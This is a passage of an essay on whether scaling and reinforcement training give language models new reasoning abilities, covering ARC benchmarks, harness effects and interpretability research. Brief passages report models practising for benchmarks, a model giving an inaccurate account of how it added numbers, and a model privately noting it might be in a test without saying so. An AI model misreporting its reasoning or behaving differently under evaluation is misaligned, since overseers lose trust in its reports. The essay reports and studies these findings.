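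Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs on models with up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result. The result might also depend on the training method, since in their experiments, letting the model try each training problem 32 times instead of 8 slightly improved its score when it was allowed many attempts at each test problem.

Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers tried longer training in the *ProRL* study. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. This fits Yue and colleagues' results, because their base models already solved most of the mathematics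 problems within a few hundred attempts and had little room to improve.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that new abilities could arise because reward training improves a model's success at small steps, which lets it complete long chains of steps that were previously out of reach. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so all 1,024 attempts in a test would almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 35% of the time.

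Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define "ability". The base model could already do every step, and with enough attempts it would have produced the full solution. But a model that wrote random tokens would also produce it eventually, so the definition needs a limit on the number of attempts. A few hundred is a sensible limit, and by that standard reward training has sometimes created new abilities.

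Both camps can accept that reward training makes models far more reliable, and that a model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves. They disagree about how far a model can get by building on easier problems. That probably depends on the training. Short runs on a narrow set of problems mostly bring out what pretraining supplied, and can make a model's methods less varied. Longer runs on varied problems of increasing difficulty can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining.

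Even where Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining alone isn't enough for most practical purposes. A base model that gives one correct answer among 256 is useful only to someone who can tell which one is correct, which is hard when no program can check the answers, as with a medical diagnosis or a business plan. Base models also scored very low on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

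## The ARC puzzles from 2019 to 2026

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 because he thought most tests of AI rewarded practice. A program's skill at Go after millions of games shows little about how quickly it could learn anything else. He designed small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, to measure how well a solver learns something new.

His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains for what it already knew and how much it practised. Leaving out several details, his measure is an average over many tasks of

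D / (P + E),

where D is how far the task goes beyond anything the system has met, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the information it got from practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at the same new game, and both started with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needed 40 units of practice and the other needed 4,990, the measure is 100 times higher for the faster learner.

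Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet tried to control them through the puzzles' design. Each puzzle has only a few examples, which keeps E small. To keep P small and roughly equal for everyone, the puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions children have very early. These include objects that persist and move as wholes, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. A puzzle that needed words or facts would favour whoever had read more, and language models have read far more than any person.

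### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, describe a family of puzzles in which the solver joins separate horizontal bars into a stack. An example of this kind might look like this:

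```
Input          Output
0 2 2 2 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 3 3      2 2 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      3 3 0 0 0
0 6 0 0 0      6 0 0 0 0
```

The three bars have dropped to the bottom and lined up on the left. But more than one rule fits this pair. The bars may have kept their order, or the longest may always go on top. If a one-cell bar in the next pair starts above a four-cell bar and stays above it in the output, that rules out sorting by length. The solver can then handle a new grid with five bars in other colours.

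An answer counts only if every cell is right. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 10 × 10 grid with ten colours, so guessing is hopeless. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of the original puzzles.

### Program search and test-time training

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first formal ARC contest. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winning entry used program search. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until it found one that turned every example input into the right output. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three and a trillion sequences of six, so a search like this can find only short rules. The entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and most solvers worked in a similar way for the next three years. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, which has run the contests since 2024.

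ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The new method was test-time training, which one entry used to reach 53.5%. Developers normally finish changing a model's parameters before using it, but test-time training keeps changing them during the test. Typically, the software hides one of a puzzle's examples, trains the network to predict it from the others, and repeats this for each example. It can also create more practice pairs by transforming the examples. Three examples in eight rotations and reflections give 24 pairs, and swapping the colours gives many more.

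This is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the network learns each new rule from a handful of examples. A network can also do fairly well without having been trained on any text. ARC Prize's announcement of its 2025 awards describes a network with about 7 million parameters that solved around 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Another system, CompressARC, trained only on the puzzle it was solving and solved 20–34%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half.

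None of these networks can write a sentence, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is not a sign of general intelligence. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles. The small networks had to combine familiar concepts in new ways, which is a narrower achievement than dealing with an unfamiliar environment.

### Reasoning models

The biggest jump came from reasoning models. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved about 5% of ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, but ARC Prize scored it on puzzles it had held back.

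*ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without test-time adaptation, such as test-time training or a long chain of thought. Developers had scaled up pretraining enormously since 2019, and people find these puzzles easy. This is the strongest evidence from ARC against the claim that pretraining alone is enough.

But ARC Prize uses the word "base" loosely. Its *Leaderboard* page applies it to standard models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 when they answer in one go, without extended reasoning, even though their developers had trained them further after pretraining. ARC Prize argues that base models fail because they can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, but the lack of computation before answering might explain the failures equally well. A model with only pretraining could do better if it wrote out long working or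 made hundreds of attempts, as base models did on mathematics problems in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the same kind of grids but used rules that have more steps or interact with each other. More than 400 people without special training tried the new puzzles and took about five minutes on each, on average. As a group they solved every puzzle, but a typical person working alone would get some wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that only two to ten people attempted each one.

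| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% |

OpenAI itself reported the scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which the consultancy IntuitionLabs lists. ARC Prize reported the 95.8%, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize tests contest entries and commercial models on different hidden puzzles, so a gap of a few points between their scores means little.

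The contest scores are also impressive because entries have to run offline on modest hardware. NVARC's network had only 4 billion parameters and cost $0.20 per puzzle. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, four teams passed 85% in 2026, and a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on that leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model independently write programs that might express a puzzle's rule and test them on the examples. Another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The method resembles the program search of 2020, except that a trained network now selects which programs to try. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

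### Practice for the test

By late 2025 ARC Prize suspected that developers' models had in effect practised for its tests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how this can happen without anyone seeing the hidden puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then trains the model on the reasoning that worked. The developer repeats this, perhaps for millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, the model will have practised something close to each of them.

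In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think evidently recognized the ARC format and recalled its colour code. ARC displays the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC, but the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

This shows that Gemini's training data included material about ARC, as expected for a famous test with public puzzles and much published code. It doesn't show that Google generated puzzles for practice, or that the model had seen any hidden ones. ARC Prize says only that it believes such practice has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". That belief fits its broader view that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge and a way to check answers.

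Experiments on small models show why practice on similar puzzles matters. Nishat and colleagues used programs that generate endless variations on the same rule, with different colours, positions and grid sizes. In more than 1,000 runs with three models, a model could become good at families of puzzles it had trained on, yet do far worse when the rule stayed the same but the grid size changed. Someone who understood the rule could still apply it to the new grids. The models had at most 2.7 billion active parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

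The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore reflect a mix of learning on the spot and skill from earlier practice, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of each. Entrants in the offline contest can't see the hidden puzzles, but they can still train on as many similar ones as they like.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. With no instructions, the player has to find out what the keys do, what the objects are, how they interact and what counts as winning. ARC Prize wanted to test exploration and the choice of goals as well as the ability to infer rules, which the older puzzles demonstrated through examples.

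An in-house studio built the games, which again rely only on core knowledge. They contain no letters, numerals, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later ones combine what the player has learned. In a game where any cell can be clicked, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences of ten clicks, so blind trial and error rarely works. The designers also checked that a program making random moves won no level after the first within a million steps.

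To keep the games different, the designers compared the programs that solve them. For example, they considered two games that each need a 200-line program too similar if one program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both.

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than that baseline. At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

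Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time, or simulate thousands of moves in its own program, without losing points. The score also excludes everything before the game began. Chollet's formula would count years of pretraining and any practice on similar games as prior knowledge or experience, which would reduce the result. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore an achievement, since it means that a trained model learns these games in as few moves as a person does, but it doesn't mean that the model has human-level efficiency by his original definition.

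### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the software around a model that determines what it sees, remembers and can do. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

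The software sends the model a series of requests over a game's many moves, and the harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long (compaction).

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

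Constantin (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She points out that with OpenAI's adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. She also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol was tested with the standard harness.

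The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, an eightfold rise in about two months with the harness unchanged. That improvement belongs to the model. Later models did better still:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | – |

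The results for Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal. For Claude Fable 5.2, Faisal gives 81.2%, while Mowshowitz gives 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Whether the other 37 points of Astra's score should be credited to the model depends on what it is being compared with. The adapter contains no information about the games and no method for solving them. It lets the model keep thoughts it had already produced. The people who set the baseline could remember their earlier moves and ideas, so comparing Astra with them is fairer with the adapter. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same software. It also tests whether a model can tell what will be worth remembering, which is a useful skill. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at this than Astra.

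Astra's result with reasoning turned off is less damaging than Constantin suggests. A model in that mode produces little hidden reasoning for the adapter to keep, so the adapter probably helped mostly by providing a fuller record of the game. Astra's reasoning mattered much more when its memory was poor. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while with the adapter it scored above 98% at both.

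Some harnesses do give the model a method for playing the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software called Schema. With it, the model decides which parts of the picture are objects, writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. With Schema and no change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the standard harness.

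The researchers ran this test themselves on games that anyone can study, and when a game went badly they reran it with a stronger setting and kept the better score. Even with some allowance for this, the gain is very large. The researchers deserve part of the credit for it because they worked out the strategy and built it into the software. Sol could carry out the strategy but hadn't settled on it by itself.

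A good harness also helps much cheaper systems. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entry ran on one graphics card without an internet connection and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It stored confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files it could consult later. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56% on the hidden games, but the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

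### Whose symbols?

ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model. It wrote down how the game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. Astra developed on its own much of the strategy that Zeng and colleagues had to build into Schema two months earlier.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus says this vindicates his case for symbols. Other ARC results support the idea that explicit rules help. Nishat and colleagues asked the same small models either to write the output grid directly or to write a program that produces it, and some of the programs solved puzzles that the direct answers never did. A program has to state a rule, which a computer then applies without error.

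But the same results can equally support Browning and LeCun's view that networks learn to use symbols. No programmer gave Astra its rules or its shorthand. Systems whose symbolic parts were written by hand have done much worse. The 2020 winner is one example, and *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a recent one. This system has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things like objects and symmetry. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each, and 31.53% of the puzzles on the contest leaderboard when combined with NVARC's network.

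That is remarkable value for money. Case and Danger offer it as proof that symbols can do some of the work, not as a reason for the field to give up networks. Still, the best systems of 2026 solved about 90% of such puzzles, and in Frieder's system a network wrote the programs. The trend favours symbols that a network constructs over symbols that people supply. Marcus could accept this and still say that the network needed symbols, while Browning and LeCun could say that nobody had to build them in, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Researchers could test how much Astra depended on its shorthand by preventing it from writing any and measuring how far its score fell.

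Astra's success is also direct evidence against the claim that constructing symbols can't produce reasoning about unfamiliar things. It had to work out rules and goals that nobody had described to it, and did so in fewer moves than most people. However, these games suit symbols unusually well. Each is a short computer program that uses discrete cells and waits for the player to move, so it always has a compact, exact set of rules to find. Nobody can describe a kitchen or a negotiation that exactly, so good performance in the games may not carry over to such settings.

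The games also limit how new an idea can be. They use only core knowledge, so a player can express any rule in terms of objects, shapes, movement and goals. People understand these ideas from early childhood, and they are common in the text that models learn from. Combining them quickly is different from forming a concept that nobody has had. Ruthenis, who expected language models to be unable to form such concepts, could say that Astra has not yet shown it can. ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

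## Evidence from inside the models

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it. A program that adds any two two-digit numbers correctly might use the schoolbook method or look up the answer in a table of all 8,100 possible sums. Only the schoolbook method would work for three-digit numbers. A model's notes, like the ones Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3, give some idea of its method, but they may be incomplete or wrong.

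Researchers can also study the network itself, which Griffiths and colleagues say is necessary for finding out how close networks come to being symbol systems. Anyone with access to a model can read the billions of numbers in it, but researchers still have to work out what those numbers do.

Much of this work is on attention heads, parallel units within each layer that can each take information from different earlier tokens. To find out what a head does, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the head's output from one run into the other, and check how the answer changes. They can also switch the head off.

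### A B A

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how models continue patterns of meaningless tokens. A prompt might give two examples of the pattern A B A, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and then the start of a third, "ks ixe", which the model should complete with "ks". Because the tokens are random, knowing which ones usually occur together doesn't help. Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old babies learn abstract rules.

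Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 95% of these problems correctly. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within each example. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching token and passes on its position rather than its identity. The model now has a marker meaning "same as the first", which works like the variable A.
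2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern using these variables. Both complete examples ended in A, so the third should too.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" look up which token has the role A in the unfinished example, and find "ks".

To test this, they paired prompts such as these:

| Pattern | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
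| A B A | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| A B B | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Each complete example ends in the same token in both prompts, but the token has a different role in each. If an early head passed on only the token, copying its output from the A B B prompt into the A B A prompt would change nothing. If it passed on the role, the copy would push the model towards "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. A fairly small set of heads had this effect.

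The model also needed these heads to answer correctly. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of the model's 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers) to get the same result.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string puzzles and in analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But the heads that mattered for the word analogies mostly differed from those that mattered for A B A. The model therefore seems to use one general strategy with partly different components for each task, rather than a single all-purpose rule system.

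The variables aren't perfectly abstract either, since the heads' outputs keep traces of the particular tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues say the model probably only approximates symbol processing. They suggest that this could explain why the content of an argument affects how models judge its logic, and that human brains may work similarly.

### Where the variables come from

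Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models had the three kinds of heads, but the older GPT-2 models did poorly at the task and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Gemma model had 2 billion parameters and the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, point to the variety of the training data. They trained networks with the smallest GPT-2's architecture from scratch on similar patterns. They then replaced a network's typical internal state for A B A with its typical state for A B B, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. A high flip rate suggests that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens.

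| Training data | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 different tokens, 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 10,000 different tokens, 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |

The network with 100 tokens and two rules answered new problems correctly but showed little sign of using the rule. A likely reason is that 100 tokens form only 9,900 ordered pairs, so a network can learn a lot about individual tokens and pairs, whereas 10,000 tokens form almost 100 million pairs. Li and Webb kept training the networks with few tokens long after those networks had mastered the task, and their flip rates eventually rose sharply too.

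The network's design mattered much less. A simple network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to master the task. This makes it more plausible that pretraining on varied text produces abstract variables without anyone building them in. But Li and Webb reproduced only part of what happens in large models. Their networks applied the rule in another way, without developing symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads.

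### The doctor and the lawyer

Sentences need roles too, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks store such structures according to a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors, published in 1990:

representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

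Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for a word, rᵢ is a list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b only rescale, mix and shift the result. Suppose "dogs" is (1, 2), the chaser's role is (1, 0) and the chased animal's role is (0, 1). Then "dogs" as the chaser gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the numbers for the chased animal go in the second column.

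McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal states of seven language models. When they replaced the original states with the formula's output, the models' behaviour changed little. They also moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

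The researchers fitted the formula only to sentences with "scientist" in other roles, but it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the models combine words and roles systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no reason to expect of networks. But the formula only describes how a model stores a structure, and a model could store a premise perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

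### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced some of the steps between a question and its answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Single units in a network often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, whose 30 million "features" often match recognizable concepts. They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others, and checked the main connections by changing the same features in the original model.

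When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore combined two facts instead of just recalling a sentence. But the model also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so it was using both methods at once.

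The model also used parallel paths for addition. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorized table to find that the sum ends in 5, since the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The model also used the table entry for 6 + 9 outside arithmetic problems, such as when predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the calculation is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted the entry for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

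The model's methods are therefore hard to sort into general rules and special tricks. A memorized table is a trick, but people also use one to add single digits, and the model could apply its table in settings that look nothing like arithmetic. The estimate is more limited because it has to be within 5 of the right answer to select the right number. That becomes harder as numbers get longer, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length. In Ruthenis's terms, the model has reusable modules, but the tracing doesn't show whether it can make new ones.

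### Steps the model doesn't write down

In the Dallas example, the model found the intermediate step, Texas, without writing it down. The more steps a model can take this way, the less it depends on its chain of thought, and the less people learn about how the model works by reading that text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a method for detecting such steps. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method measures how changes in the internal state affect the model's chance of writing that word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. The researchers can then list the words that a given state makes more likely. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

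In one test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list showed "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. Neither number appeared in the text the model was writing. Across many such trials, the expected result appeared more often in larger models.

These tests record whether a result appears, so they don't measure the longest chain of steps a model can complete. Both 3² − 2 and the Dallas question take two steps. The fixed number of layers sets a limit, but the theorems about transformers don't establish how close trained models come to that limit.

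The silent steps seem to rely on a small part of the model's internal state. Anthropic calls this part a workspace, after a theory about how the brain makes information available for deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares processing inside the workspace to planning a shopping trip, and processing outside it to adjusting one's posture. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex silent reasoning. Tenenbaum describes a somewhat similar separation in the brain between language and other thinking, but here a single network trained largely on text has developed both.

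The workspace also helps to distinguish following a rule from reasoning about it. When a passage required a past-tense verb, the model chose one correctly without "past" appearing in its workspace. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. A model can therefore apply a grammatical rule automatically and also represent it as something to report, much as people do.

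### What changes as models grow

Bigger models may represent ideas more abstractly as well as knowing more. When Lindsey and colleagues gave models the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a similar trend across model generations, but reports that the trend follows the models' overall development more than their parameter count.

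*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, January 2026) suggests that the effects of scale depend on the subject. Anderson recorded the internal states of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, during more than 25,000 chains of thought. One measure was the number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variation in those states. A small number means that the states stay within a narrow range of patterns.

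| Subject | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

The larger model's chains of thought also followed more similar paths through these states in law and formed more distinct clusters in programming. Anderson concludes that scale reorganizes reasoning in some fields and leaves it unchanged in others.

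The evidence for this is weak. The smaller model was Llama 3 and the larger was Llama 3.1, so they differed in more than size. The number 501 also appears three times, which suggests the measurement may have a ceiling. If so, a change in mathematics might not have shown up. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that scale helps less in mathematics, because a model can improve without its internal states becoming simpler.

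Anderson also trained a program to predict the model's final internal state on legal problems from the very start of its chain of thought. A second program identified the correct answer from this prediction 63.6% of the time. In those cases, the model may have determined much of its answer before it wrote most of its reasoning.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

In Quanta Magazine, John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. A chain of thought appears to show such steps, but it could help the model without accurately describing what the model does.

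Reasoning models' scores show that writing out intermediate steps helps. When a calculation has too many consecutive steps for one pass through the network, some trace of it also has to appear in the text.

But a reasoning trace may not accurately explain how the model reached its answer. Claude could work on 3² − 2 while copying words about a painting, so the calculation behind a token may have nothing to do with its meaning. And when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, although they had found a different method inside the model. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but developed a different way of adding during training.

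The model gave this explanation after it had already answered, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written beforehand is equally unreliable. Anthropic's 2026 safety tests are more relevant to that question. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the model's workspace when its output didn't mention that it might be in a test. Removing these representations sometimes made the model behave worse, so someone reading only the output would have missed something that affected its behaviour.

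Other results suggest that what a model can say and what it does are closely connected. When researchers asked the model to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the workspace, and replacing it with "rugby" made the model name rugby. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new representations from its workspace undid most of the improvement.

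Researchers can test whether a model relies on a step in its chain of thought by changing that step and letting the model continue. For example, they might change an intermediate result from 17 to 19. If the model relies on that result, it should reach a different answer or notice the mistake. If it gives the original answer without comment, it probably didn't need that step.

### How much researchers can see

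Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes each head's attention pattern as given, so it can miss the kind of mechanism Yang and colleagues found. The published examples show that a mechanism exists, but not how often models use it. A shortcut may also be harder to notice than a neat chain of steps, because researchers have to recognize a mechanism before they can label it.

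Most of these studies examine short tasks in models that are small or at least a year old. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out about two years before AI systems began proving famous conjectures, and its addition circuits don't show how a newer model finds a proof. To test Ruthenis's view, researchers could trace a model while it learns an unfamiliar game and check whether it builds a new mechanism for the game's rules or only fills in the slots of one it already had.

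## What rising test scores show

Most arguments for scaling rely on the rise in models' test scores, which are easy to compare even though it is difficult to trace how the newest models reason.

### Error and ability

A scaling law relates a model's loss on text it hasn't seen to the computing power C used to train it:

L = a × C⁻ᵏ

Researchers estimate the positive numbers a and k from smaller training runs. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites values of k from 0.07 to 0.35 across vision, language and audio. Halving the loss takes about 20,000 times the computing power if k is 0.07, and about seven times if k is 0.35.

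The formula has no term for abilities, and the loss is an average over every kind of token. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to add and gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 10%. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2, but its average loss falls by 0.0022. Slightly better guesses about names or punctuation could lower the average by the same amount. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in what they can do, as Shinnick and colleagues found when they trained models on the stack task.

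Many developers still expect abilities to follow from lower loss because, like Patel's believer, they think that predicting text well takes some understanding of its subject. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this idea the compression hypothesis because it assumes that a model has to find compact patterns in text it can't memorize. The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't predict which part of the world a model will learn about next.

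Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, writing as philosophers of science, separate two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss falls as a power law as computing power increases. It would be false if the curve flattened. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability is missing, a supporter can always say that the model is still too small.

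They are right about the strong hypothesis in that form, but a supporter can make it testable by naming an ability, a test and a computing budget in advance. Pluralists suspect that the sudden jumps are partly an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and they may be right. They cite experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues in which GPT models' apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared when the scoring counted how many tokens were wrong. If abilities improve smoothly, researchers can extrapolate them to make predictions that later results could prove wrong.

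### Failures that later disappeared

Supporters of scaling often argue that later models have done things skeptics said models couldn't do, so the remaining failures will probably be fixed too. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument against Gary Marcus in 2022, pointing out that newer models had fixed most of the errors on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that right answers had become more likely, but thought the models had only been trained on more examples of how people use words and still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and a colleague could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day.

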